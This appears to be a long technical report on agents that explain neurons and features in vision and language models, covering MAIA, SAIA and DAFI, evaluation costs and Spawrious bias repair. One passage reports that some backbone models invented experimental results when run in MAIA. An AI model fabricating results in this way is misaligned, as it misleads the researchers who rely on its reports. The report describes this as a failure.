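Oikarinen and colleagues therefore scored each label by its correlation with the neuron's activation over a whole collection, the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. If aᵢ is the activation for photograph i, and cᵢ is 1 when the photograph contains what the label names and 0 when it does not, the score is the average over all photographs of

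(aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. A perfect label scores 1, and a label unrelated to the activations scores about 0.

The activations are easy to compute, but people have to say what is in the photographs, and labelling all 50,000 would cost about $600 for each description. A small random sample would not work either, because if a label names a dog breed that appears in 50 of the photographs, a random sample of 180 will usually contain none of those 50.

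The researchers instead chose photographs that were likely to affect the score. A model called SigLIP, which matches images with texts much as CLIP does, estimated whether each photograph contained the concept. They then drew photographs with probability proportional to the size of

(aᵢ − μₐ)(ĉᵢ − μ_ĉ),

where ĉᵢ is SigLIP's estimate. This favours photographs that both activate the neuron strongly and seem to contain the concept, but it also picks up cases where the two disagree. One draw in five ignored these probabilities and was completely random, so any photograph could appear. When calculating the score, the researchers gave less weight to photographs they had been more likely to draw, which corrects for the uneven sampling.

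The raters, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 23% of the time. Such errors matter most for rare concepts, because mistaken sightings can outnumber real ones. Three people rated each photograph, and the researchers combined their answers using Bayes' rule. If k of m raters say that the concept is present, β is the probability that it is present before anyone has looked, and η is the error rate, then the probability that it really is present is

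β(1−η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1−η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1−β)ηᵏ(1−η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

With β set at 5%, two votes out of three give only a 15% probability that the concept is present, whereas a simple majority vote would count it as present. Three votes out of three give 66%. The researchers also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each photograph as β. If that estimate is 50%, two votes out of three raise the probability to 77%.

The full study covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 photographs each, and cost $2,160. Reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority voting would have cost about $90,000.

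### MAIA against four other methods

The two classifiers were ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the ResNet-152 that MAIA's developers used, and ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. All the neurons came from one late layer of each. The other methods were:

- CLIP-Dissect, which picks the word that best matches a neuron's activations over a collection.
- INVERT, which picks the ImageNet category that best separates high activations from low ones.
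- Linear Explanations, which fits a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", to the full range of activations. In this comparison it could use only one concept.
- Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which has pretrained models write a description based on the images that activate the neuron most.

*Beyond Top Activations* reports these average correlations, for three ways of combining the ratings:

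| Classifier and ratings | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, majority vote | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| ResNet-50, β = 5% | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| ResNet-50, β from SigLIP | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| ViT-B-16, majority vote | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| ViT-B-16, β = 5% | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
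| ViT-B-16, β from SigLIP | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.126 |

MAIA came last on ResNet-50 with every method the researchers used to combine the ratings. On ViT-B-16, it came last with two methods and third with one. A smaller version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), also put MAIA last on ResNet-50, but third on ViT-B-16 with both Bayesian methods. MAIA's rank is therefore fairly secure on ResNet-50 but not on ViT-B-16.

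Many of the gaps are small. The standard errors are about 0.01 on ResNet-50 and between 0.01 and 0.02 on ViT-B-16, so MAIA may be no worse than DnD. But the gap between MAIA and Linear Explanations is statistically significant on both classifiers.

Linear Explanations has an advantage when SigLIP supplies β, because it also uses SigLIP to choose its labels. Without SigLIP's estimates in the ratings, its lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B-16 is small enough to be due to chance. This advantage doesn't explain MAIA's result, since MAIA ranked no higher when the ratings came only from people.

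All the scores are low. Oikarinen and colleagues think one reason is that many ResNet-50 neurons are polysemantic and activate on a large share of images. One responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can describe it well. Some ViT-B-16 neurons were much easier to describe, including one that seems to activate only on mountain goats and ibex. Labels for several of these neurons scored above 0.5.

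The researchers give two reasons why MAIA and DnD did not beat simpler methods. Both methods focus on the images that activate a neuron most, so their labels can be too specific to predict weaker activations. The quality of their labels also varies more from neuron to neuron. MAIA produced the best label for one neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but described some others as having "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters cannot look for in a photograph.

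MAIA's prompt probably contributed to the problem. It focused the experiments on the strongest responses, whereas the study scored labels across the full range of activations. An agent that was also told to predict weak activations might do better with the same tools.

The choice of test images may also have favoured the one-shot methods. They generally selected their labels using the same ImageNet photographs that the raters saw, while MAIA relied partly on generated pictures. The raters were not experts, which could favour simple labels over ones that require special knowledge. On the other hand, MAIA used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a better backbone than the GPT-4V of its original evaluation.

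The study supports the claim that MAIA describes neurons better than MILAN. In a preliminary comparison of eight methods that used SigLIP instead of human raters, MAIA scored 0.140 on ResNet-50 and MILAN scored 0.092. MAIA's lead on ViT-B-16 was much larger, 0.150 to 0.019, but less informative, because MILAN is designed for neurons that return a grid of activations. These neurons return a single number, so the researchers filled the grid with copies of it. None of the five methods in the human study had this problem. MILAN also scored lowest of the eight on both classifiers, so beating it was an easier test than beating CLIP-Dissect, which Rott Shaham and colleagues had found to be close to MAIA on two of their three models.

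### The price of a description

Describing neurons with MAIA cost about 65 cents per neuron for ResNet-50 and $1.16 for ViT-B-16, based on 100 neurons from each. These figures include second attempts, because MAIA produced no description the first time for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the ViT-B-16 neurons. At the same rates, describing every neuron would cost about $1,300 for the ResNet-50 layer and $3,600 for the ViT-B-16 layer.

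*Beyond Top Activations* gives no prices for the one-shot methods but estimates how long each would take to describe all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer on a single graphics processor:

| Method | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 5 minutes |
| MILAN, INVERT or Linear Explanations | 1 hour |
| DnD | 55 hours |
| MAIA | 255 hours |

MAIA takes about seven and a half minutes per neuron, about 3,000 times as long as CLIP-Dissect. The researchers tried to save money by running MAIA on three freely available vision-language models from 2024. These models could not write working code, and when the prompt was long, they ignored the images and responded only to the last few words.

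### Agents for sparse-autoencoder features

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models might do better on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, which would make it easier to describe than a polysemantic neuron. Several agents introduced in 2025 and 2026 describe such features in language models, where test inputs are text and need no image generator.

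*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that one-shot explanations of these features tend to be too broad, the opposite fault to MAIA's labels. It finds that the most useful sentences for exposing an overly broad explanation are close to the concept but don't activate the feature. Random sentences, like the random wrong choices in FIND, are less likely to expose the mistake.

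*SAGE* (2025) uses four language models to explain a feature. The first proposes explanations based on text that strongly activates the feature. The second writes new text to test an explanation, the third examines the resulting activations, and the fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine the explanation. The test is repeated until the fourth model accepts an explanation.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how much such revision helps. Their agent, DAFI, writes a first explanation of a feature and then has up to ten rounds to improve it. In each round, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, along with similar texts that should not. If A is the share of the first group that do activate it, and B the share of the second group that do not, the Input score is

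2AB / (A + B).

The score is high only if both shares are high. When A is low, the agent usually narrows the explanation to the words that activated the feature. When B is low, it adds exclusions and writes harder near misses.

On 100 features of the small language model Gemma-2-2B, revision raised the average Input score from 82.1% for the first explanation to 91.4%. These runs began with examples from Neuronpedia, a public database of features and the texts that activate them. In a second set of runs, DAFI found its own examples by testing every token in the model's vocabulary, at first with only the start-of-text marker before it. Its first explanations averaged only 72.7%, but revision raised the score to 88.5%, so experiments made up for most of the disadvantage of starting without good examples.

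Some of this gain may be luck. The agent revises until its scores pass and returns the best round, which may have scored highest because its test texts happened to be easy. DAFI also outscored *SAGE*, which reached 78.3% on the same measure. But DAFI's explanations had already scored higher than that before any revision, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether running more tests helps.

Other researchers also use repeated testing. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* hypothesizes that some features seem impossible to explain because researchers ask for an explanation in one attempt, and its agents refine explanations through targeted experiments. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports better explanations of features in Gemma-2 models than one-shot methods produce.

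The choice of score affects such comparisons. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that standard interpretability measures for vision autoencoder features do not correlate with one another or with a score based on predicting activations from descriptions, so a gain on one measure may not appear on another.

DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature. On a smaller set of 25 features, Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, reached an Input score of 94.0% without a budget but used 13.3 million tokens per feature. With a restricted budget, it scored 84.0% and used 3.1 million tokens per feature.

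DAFI also tests how a feature affects the model's output, which no collection of activating texts can show. It increases the feature's activation while the model processes a text and records which next words become more or less likely. One feature activates on text about tourism, and increasing it makes the model more likely to name places such as Malibu and Kauai. Another activates on the word "progress", but increasing it makes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" more likely, and these have no apparent connection to "progress".

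Liu and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features for which both had passed their tests. Of these features, 70.7% responded to one concept and promoted another. An accurate description of what activates a feature is thus often a poor guide to its effect.

Revision helped here too. A method called Token Change also intervenes on the feature but describes the results in a single pass. It scored 27.8% on how well its descriptions matched the changes in output, compared with DAFI's 66.7%. Token Change used about 4,800 tokens per feature, less than a hundredth of DAFI's total, although DAFI's total also covers its other descriptions.

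### One-shot descriptions of monkey neurons

A study of macaque monkeys suggests that a single pass can achieve a lot when it starts from good evidence. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) described 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. Experimenters had recorded the neurons' electrical spikes while the monkeys looked at natural images. The study used a "digital twin" of each area, a network trained on the recordings to predict how every neuron would respond to a new image.

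The researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins and kept the 15 that activated each neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each photograph and summarized the captions into one hypothesis about what excites the neuron and another about what suppresses it. An image generator then drew new pictures from each hypothesis, and the twin predicted the neuron's response. Gemini did not use these responses to revise its hypotheses, so the descriptions are one-shot even though the researchers tested them by experiment.

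For 96.1% of V4 neurons, pictures based on the exciting hypothesis produced a response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images. Randomly chosen photographs did so for only about 10%. Pictures based on the suppressing hypothesis pushed 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile. In V1, the exciting hypotheses were as successful as in V4, but the suppressing ones worked for only 56% of neurons, perhaps because the fine visual patterns that suppress V1 neurons are hard to describe in words.

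These success rates are very high, but the test is easier than the one used for MAIA in *Beyond Top Activations*. A picture can excite a neuron strongly even if the description omits a second concept or includes irrelevant details. The researchers also shifted, resized and rotated the pictures to suit each neuron, and the responses came from the twins rather than the monkeys. The comparison did not include an agent, so further experiments might have improved the descriptions.

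### When experiments are worth the cost

On current evidence, one-shot methods are the better choice for labelling a whole layer so that people can search it. They take minutes or hours, and CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations predicted activations at least as well as MAIA. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it is the only one of the five methods that fits its labels to the whole range of activations. Much of the disadvantage of a fixed set of examples may therefore come from focusing on the images that activate a neuron most.

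Describing a neuron that responds to several concepts does not necessarily require experiments either. When Linear Explanations could use several concepts per neuron, its automated score on ResNet-50 rose from 0.241 to 0.377, with no new images. This works if each concept appears often enough in the image collection and the method has a name for it. If a concept is missing from the collection, only a new input can show that the neuron responds to it, and the agent still has to choose to test it.

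Experiments have a clearer advantage when two features nearly always occur together, like the dogs and the grass, or when the examples fit several rules, as they often did for FIND's relation functions. Experiments are also needed to find out how a neuron or feature affects the model's output, but these have to be interventions inside the model, like DAFI's, not edits to pictures.

The two approaches can be combined. *Open source automated interpretability* proposes labelling features cheaply by two methods and sending those with conflicting labels to an agent. For the ResNet-50 layer, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations could label all 2,048 neurons in just over an hour, and MAIA could then study the 100 with the most doubtful labels for about $65.

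## Could MAIA find and repair faults in an image classifier?

An image classifier can learn to recognize dogs partly by the places where people photograph them. The background is then a spurious feature, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in general. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether MAIA could identify the neurons affected by such a fault, so that they could drop those neurons and retrain the classifier's last step. Accuracy on dogs in changed surroundings rose from 73.1% to 83.7%. They also had MAIA search a second classifier for faults that nobody had planted, but they didn't measure how reliable that search was or try to repair what it found.

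### Dogs that change places

The repair experiment used a collection of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, which Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, built to test whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. The MIT group chose its easy "one-to-one" version, which gives each breed one usual background in training and a different one in testing:

| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in testing |
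|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | desert | dirt |
| Labrador | dirt | desert |
| Dachshund | jungle | snow |
| Corgi | snow | jungle |

Each breed's usual background appears in 97% of its pictures in one half of the training data and in 87% in the other. The remaining pictures show a beach, whatever the breed. In the test pictures, bulldogs and labradors swap backgrounds, as do dachshunds and corgis. A classifier that relied only on the usual backgrounds would therefore get every test picture wrong.

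The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 22,810 pictures and set aside another 2,534 with the same misleading pairings. The trained classifier identified the correct breed in 73.1% of the test pictures. Lynch and colleagues got about 72% when they trained the same kind of network in the ordinary way, although their classifiers were right 98 to 99% of the time when the backgrounds matched those in training. The network had evidently learned a good deal about dogs, but it also relied on the backgrounds.

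### Sorting the neurons

The final layer of this ResNet-18 has 512 neurons. A simple classifier, called a logistic regression, can turn their activations into a choice of breed. If aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, the score for breed k is

bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼaⱼ,

and the classifier picks the breed with the highest score. To find the most informative neurons, the researchers chose the weights w that minimize

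prediction error + λ Σ |wₖⱼ|.

The second term, known as ℓ1 regularization, penalizes the absolute size of every weight. A neuron's weights stay at exactly zero unless the neuron improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The researchers adjusted λ until 50 neurons had nonzero weights.

This step cannot remove the fault by itself, because when nearly every bulldog is pictured in a desert, a neuron that responds to sand is very informative about bulldogs.

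MAIA then studied each of the 50 neurons separately, using its tools for generating and editing pictures, and labelled it "selective" or "spurious". A selective neuron had to respond to only one breed, in any setting. A spurious neuron responded to more than one breed or depended on something other than the dog. For a neuron whose exemplars all show bulldogs in the desert, useful tests would be a bulldog in snow and a labrador in the desert. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA often tried all four breeds in different environments, and tested the background when all the exemplars shared one.

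The researchers gave MAIA a lot of help in the prompt. They named the four breeds and the five settings in the training pictures, defined both labels, and suggested testing the effects of breeds and backgrounds. They also warned against pictures unlike the training data, such as close-ups or pictures of people. They did not reveal which background went with which breed, but four breeds and five settings make only 20 combinations, so MAIA could test them all without guessing the pairings. The experiment therefore tests whether MAIA can check neurons for a known kind of fault, not whether it would have suspected the backgrounds without a hint.

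MAIA also had instructions to lean towards "spurious" when unsure. This is sensible if several neurons respond to each breed, because losing one good neuron then does little harm, while keeping a bad one lets the classifier rely on the background again. But the definition of "spurious" is rather broad. A neuron that responds to bulldogs and corgis in any setting carries no information about the background and could help to tell those breeds from the other two, but MAIA had to reject it.

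MAIA kept 22 of the 50 neurons. The researchers fitted a new logistic regression to those 22, this time without the ℓ1 penalty, on the 2,534 images they had set aside, which still had the misleading pairings.

### What the controls rule out

The researchers compared the result with those from several other ways of choosing neurons. "Balanced" data means pictures in which breeds are no longer correlated with particular backgrounds.

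| Choice of neurons | Number | Balanced data? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 512 | no | 0.731 |
| ℓ1 regression | 50 | no | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | no | 0.705 |
| ℓ1 regression, higher penalty | 22 | no | 0.757 |
| MILAN captions | 23 | no | 0.786 |
| GPT-4V captions of exemplars | 23 | no | 0.690 |
| MAIA | 22 | no | 0.837 |
| ℓ1 regression, penalty tuned for accuracy | 147 | yes | 0.830 |
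| ℓ1 regression | 22 | yes | 0.865 |

Cutting the network down to 50 neurons raised accuracy from 0.731 to 0.779 before MAIA did anything, so the fair baseline for its choices is 0.779. Using fewer neurons does not automatically improve accuracy. Random selections, averaged over 100 draws, did worse than the full 50, as did the 22 neurons selected with ℓ1 regression.

The ℓ1 comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of neuron choice, because the researchers used the ℓ1 regression's penalized weights directly but fit a new model without a penalty to the neurons MAIA chose. Refitting the 22 ℓ1 neurons without a penalty would have isolated it. The random sets also got the unpenalized fit and averaged only 0.705, so the fit alone is unlikely to explain MAIA's result.

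The two caption controls are the most relevant to whether experiments are worth running. For each, the researchers read captions of the 50 neurons and kept those that described dogs and not their surroundings. Selecting neurons by MILAN's captions gave an accuracy of 0.786, slightly better than using all 50. GPT-4V's captions gave 0.690, which is worse than the original classifier and no better than choosing neurons at random. As with the dogs on grass, exemplars alone may not distinguish a neuron that responds to bulldogs anywhere from one that responds to them only in the desert.

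MAIA and the captioning version both used GPT-4V, so a more capable model can't explain the gap between 0.690 and 0.837. But unlike the captioning version, MAIA had a strict prompt about selective and spurious neurons and could run experiments. Giving GPT-4V the same prompt with only the exemplars would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the experiments.

Chance also matters, because accuracy depends heavily on which 20 or so neurons remain. The paper gives a spread of 0.05 for the random sets. If that is a standard deviation, MAIA's result is about 2.6 standard deviations above the random average, which would rarely happen by chance. Its lead over MILAN is only about one standard deviation, so that comparison is much less certain.

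### Was balanced data really out of reach?

Rott Shaham and colleagues stress that MAIA came close to the accuracy of retraining on balanced data without using any balanced data itself. Their balanced runs used only 320 pictures each, and they averaged the results over ten sets of pictures. With 22 neurons, retraining on balanced data beat MAIA by 2.8 percentage points and needed no agent. It is probably the better first step for anyone who can collect a few hundred balanced pictures.

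MAIA's own tools could have supplied balanced pictures. MAIA made its test pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Lynch's team had made the whole dataset with version 1.4, so MAIA could produce a corgi in the jungle that looked much like the dataset's own. In effect, it made small balanced sets of pictures and used them to judge neurons one at a time. A simpler method would be to generate 16 pictures of each of the 20 combinations, 320 in all, and retrain on those directly. The published controls do not include this method or a fixed script that measures every neuron on the same 20 combinations. Either might have worked as well as the agent.

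Existing training methods also do well on this version of the dataset. Lynch and colleagues tested several that exploit the difference between the two halves of the training data. One, CORAL, penalizes a network if the averages and correlations of its features differ between the halves, which discourages it from relying on a cue whose frequency changes. CORAL reached 83.9% with a ResNet-18, and the best method, CausIRL, reached 84.2%. Neither used balanced data. MAIA's 83.7% is similar, though the comparison is rough because the training details differed. Unlike MAIA, these methods need to know which half each picture came from.

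### One dataset and one selection

All of this evidence comes from one trained network and one published selection of neurons. MAIA might keep a different set in another run, and the paper gives no range for its result.

The dataset also suits the method unusually well. The fault always involves the background, which is easy to separate from the dog. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that a segmentation model prompted with the word "dog" failed to find a dog in less than 0.1% of the images. A medical classifier that relied on a faint mark left by a scanner would be harder to test, because the agent would have to detect the mark and generate convincing scans with and without it.

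Success on one dataset of this kind poorly predicts success on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined 22 methods for reducing reliance on spurious features. The best method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++. The paper did not include Spawrious, but its result is a good reason to test any repair method on a second dataset before recommending it.

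The network matters too. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025), test accuracy on Spawrious was 81% with the pretrained network DINO-v2 and 37% with another, MoCo-v3, which seemed to rely mostly on the backgrounds. MAIA can only choose among a network's existing neurons. If few of them respond to a breed regardless of its surroundings, discarding the rest will not produce a good classifier.

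### Searching for faults nobody planted

In the second, broader task, the MIT group had MAIA study the output of the ImageNet classifier ResNet-152 for one class at a time, such as "labrador retriever", rather than a neuron inside the network. The researchers told MAIA the name of the class and asked it to find settings in which the score was low even though the object was present, or in which only part of the class scored highly. They suggested looking for biases related to gender, ethnicity, context or breed, but did not say what was wrong with any class.

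According to MIT CSAIL, MAIA found that the classifier was likely to misclassify black labradors, which suggests a bias towards yellow ones. For the class "flagpole", MAIA found that the classifier behaved much the same way on all the pictures MAIA generated.

These findings are harder to assess than the Spawrious result because no test accuracy supports them. A generated picture of a black labrador may look more like some other black dog, in which case a low score would be correct. Comparing the classifier's error rates on real photographs of black and yellow labradors would show whether it does worse on black ones.

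A low score is also not quite the same thing as a mistake. If zₖ is the network's raw output for class k, the probability it assigns to class c is

exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Adding a tennis ball to a picture of a labrador can lower the labrador's probability simply by raising the output for "tennis ball", since the class probabilities must add up to one. The classifier may still rank "labrador" first, so MAIA has to check the other classes before it reports a failure.

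The prompts for both tasks kept the rule that MAIA should update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than before. That rule suits neither task. In the Spawrious experiment, MAIA was looking for neurons that stop responding when, for example, a bulldog moves from sand to snow, and half of the bias search is about low scores.

On their web page, Rott Shaham and colleagues call the bias search a preliminary demonstration, and in the paper they acknowledge that it reveals only broad categories of failure. Their warning that a fault may exist even if MAIA finds no sign of it applies to the flagpoles. If the classifier fails on one flagpole picture in 50, a test of 30 random flagpole pictures would miss the fault about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). An agent that chooses its tests well can do better, but one that keeps generating flagpoles against a blue sky will do worse. *Automated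 Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes a later agent, SAIA, whose main task is this kind of search.

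## Why did agents settle on wrong explanations, and does checking their own work help?

MAIA sometimes stopped experimenting too early. In one failure that Rott Shaham and colleagues document, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than the exemplars had. It then wrote a label to fit that one picture and finished without testing other explanations. SAIA, the 2025 agent built on MAIA's tools, has to test each conclusion on new pictures and resumes experimenting if the conclusion predicts the results badly.

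### Faults of reasoning and faults of tools

An underwater picture may combine blue light, blur, fish and coral, and the neuron could be responding to any of them. Pictures of a fish on a market stall and of an empty blue room would help separate these explanations.

MAIA's rule of revising a hypothesis only after finding higher activations may have made the mistake more likely, because later pictures might never have activated the neuron more strongly than the underwater one did.

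MIT CSAIL reports that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis and sometimes draws a conclusion from very little evidence. The eight human experts who used MAIA's tools made a median of seven interactions per neuron, but up to 39 on difficult ones.

In such cases the measurements can be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Faulty tools cause a different problem because MAIA may reason correctly about a picture that doesn't show what it asked for. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that the editing model sometimes removed the wrong object, or changed too much or too little of the picture. The image generator was unreliable when a prompt said what to leave out, as in "a flagpole without a flag". If the flag appears anyway and the score stays the same, an agent may conclude that flags make no difference.

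A better image generator would help with the flagpole, but it would not have made MAIA test other explanations for the underwater picture. The faults can also combine. If the generator adds an unrequested fish and that picture produces the highest activation, MAIA may include the fish in its label.

Some backbone models failed before they had any results to interpret. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with LLaVA-Next, an open vision-language model, or Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the models invented experimental results or copied the examples in the documentation. One of those examples measures the activation for "a dog standing on the grass", so an agent that copies it tests the neuron on dogs on grass regardless of what the neuron responds to.

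### How SAIA checks a conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* gives SAIA a model's score for one kind of object, such as a vase, and asks it to find which other visual attributes the score depends on. For example, the model might rely on flowers to recognize the vase. Three of SAIA's seven developers had worked on MAIA, and the two agents experiment in much the same way. SAIA runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

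SAIA drops MAIA's rule about higher activations. It can also edit the exemplars themselves, which MAIA could not do. If the generator keeps producing the wrong image for a prompt, SAIA can start from a real photograph instead.

When SAIA reaches a conclusion, the surrounding software runs a check:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion. It writes ten prompts for pictures of the object with the claimed attribute and ten for pictures of the object without it.
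2. An image generator called Flux draws the 20 pictures.
3. The model under study scores them.
4. The software compares the two average scores. If they are not far enough apart, SAIA gets the pictures and scores back and begins another round of experiments.

The developers set the required gap by experiment. The check is similar to the predictive evaluation of MAIA's labels, but it takes place while the agent can still revise its explanation. It is also stricter in one respect, because the pictures without the attribute still show the object. A test of whether a vase detector relies on flowers needs a second group of vases without flowers, because an unrelated picture, such as a red bus, would score low whether or not the detector relies on flowers.

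The prompt for the next round attributes the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make SAIA less likely to defend it. SAIA receives the 20 generated pictures and the ten highest-scoring real photographs. The instructions are to group all the high-scoring pictures from either set and look for what they have in common, which makes it harder to base an explanation on one striking picture.

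SAIA stops when a conclusion passes the check. If none has passed after ten rounds, it returns the conclusion that best matched the scores. Most runs end after two to four rounds. A full ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

### From educational settings to child interaction

A poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* shows SAIA checking its conclusion that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. Three of the pictures with such a setting scored 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, and three without one scored 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44. If the conclusion were right, the picture that scored 0.41 should have scored high, but its score was the lowest of the six.

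SAIA then compared the pictures and found that those of a child interacting with the bear scored highest. Educational settings without people scored only moderately, and changing a lone bear's surroundings made little difference. SAIA therefore narrowed its explanation from "educational settings" to "child interaction".

The first conclusion was an understandable mistake, because a picture of a teddy bear in a classroom is likely to include a child. The second conclusion may still be slightly wrong. The developers' test bed includes a teddy bear detector that relies on a young person being present. If the example used this detector, the child does not have to interact with the bear, and a picture of a child ignoring the bear would have been a useful test.

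In another example, SAIA replaced its conclusion. It first concluded that a suit detector relied on corporate settings, but some office pictures scored low and some pictures from other settings scored high. In the next round it compared men and women in suits, and concluded that the detector relied on the wearer being a man. The pictures shown of men scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and those of women between 0.17 and 0.27.

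### Detectors with a known fault

To find out how often SAIA's conclusions are right, the developers built 130 object-recognition models, each with a fault they had chosen. There are 18 kinds of fault, in four groups:

| Group | Attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | five colours, two materials | a bus detector that relies on the bus being red |
| Context | six settings, and the object's state | a keyboard detector that relies on someone typing |
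| Demographic | gender and age | an apron detector that relies on a woman wearing it |
| Counterfactual demographic | the same, with the usual association reversed | an apron detector that relies on a man wearing it |

Each model combines two existing ones. Grounding DINO, the detector behind MAIA's synthetic neurons, looks for the object. A second model looks for the attribute: SigLIP for colours, materials and contexts, and a face classifier called FairFace for gender and age. If O(x) is the object detector's score for picture x, the combined model returns

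- a random number between 0 and 0.1, if the object is absent;
- O(x), if the object and the attribute are both present;
- (1 − α) · O(x), if the object is present without the attribute.

The number α sets the strength of the reliance, and the paper states that higher values mean stronger reliance. The poster's formula, which uses 1 − α, agrees with this. The paper's main text could be read as multiplying the score by α itself, which would make reliance weaker as α rises. The appendix is inconsistent, since it labels α = 1 as "no discount" but also reports that accuracy falls as α rises, as the poster's formula implies.

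Suppose a bird detector relies on beaches, and O(x) is 0.8 for a bird in a forest. With α = 0.9, the final score is 0.08, about the same as for a picture with no bird. With α = 0.5, the score is 0.4, and the fault is harder to see because a clear picture of a forest bird, with O(x) at 0.9, would score 0.45, while a blurred bird on a beach might score only 0.5.

SAIA's prompt gave it some help in finding these faults. It lists settings, race, gender, age, lighting and camera angle as possible sources of bias, and its two sample answers concern white dogs and surfboards on a beach. Most of the built-in faults concern colour, setting, gender or age, and they include the colour white and beach settings. The test bed therefore measures how well an agent finds familiar kinds of fault, and is less informative about faults that nobody would think to list.

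### What the check added

The developers' main measure is predictiveness. For each explanation, they generate ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and count how many of the 20 fall on the expected side of a threshold. Guessing would get half right on average.

SAIA's developers compared it with three alternatives. The first was a one-shot description based on the highest-scoring photographs, in the style of MILAN. The second was a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and backbone but no self-check. The third ran ten such agents independently and kept the explanation with the highest predictiveness.

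SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. It ended well above all three alternatives and close to the predictiveness of the correct descriptions, which is the practical maximum. Scores were lower at α = 0.5, where SAIA improved more erratically in the early rounds and took longer to level off.

Part of this rise is built into the method. SAIA keeps revising until it passes the self-check, and predictiveness is almost the same test, so predictiveness should improve with more attempts, even if some of the improvement comes from luck in which pictures were used.

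The group of ten agents is a good control for the number of attempts. It had as many attempts as SAIA was allowed, and the developers chose its best explanation using the same score they used to compare the methods. SAIA still did better, usually with only two to four rounds, so extra attempts alone do not explain its lead.

Independent attempts help most when they go wrong in different ways. If each agent had an independent 30% chance of finding the fault, at least one of ten would find it 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). But ten copies of the same model may all begin by associating suits with offices and stop there. SAIA instead starts its second attempt with pictures that contradict the explanation from its first.

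SAIA's advantage is smaller when explanations are compared with the true descriptions. GPT-4 was given the correct description of each model and two candidate explanations, one of them SAIA's, and chose the closer match. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's in 59% to 62% of trials, depending on the alternative; 50% would mean no preference. SAIA's lead was smaller at α = 0.5.

A rate of 60% could mean that SAIA was better on 60% of the models and worse on 40%. It could also mean that SAIA was clearly better on a fifth of the models and GPT-4 guessed on the rest because the two explanations were equally good. GPT-4 may also have missed some real differences, as it did when comparing descriptions for FIND.

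GPT-4 preferred SAIA about as strongly over the MAIA-style agent as over the one-shot description. By this measure, experiments without a check seem to have added little to what the highest-scoring photographs already showed. The comparison is indirect, because GPT-4 did not judge the two alternatives against each other.

Testing and refining has had mixed results elsewhere too. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that 38% of 50 one-shot explanations of language-model features failed in identifiable ways, such as being too broad or too narrow. But an agent that could test and refine its explanations only matched the scores of Delphi, an existing one-shot method. Human experts scored lower than both, so the scores may not reflect the qualities an expert would look for.

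### Two attributes at once

Another ten models each rely on two attributes. Five require both, such as a bench detector that responds fully only to wooden benches on a beach. The other five need only one, so a bench detector of this kind would respond fully to any wooden bench or any bench on a beach.

| Models (five of each type) | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
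| Both attributes required (AND) | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both attributes required (AND) | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
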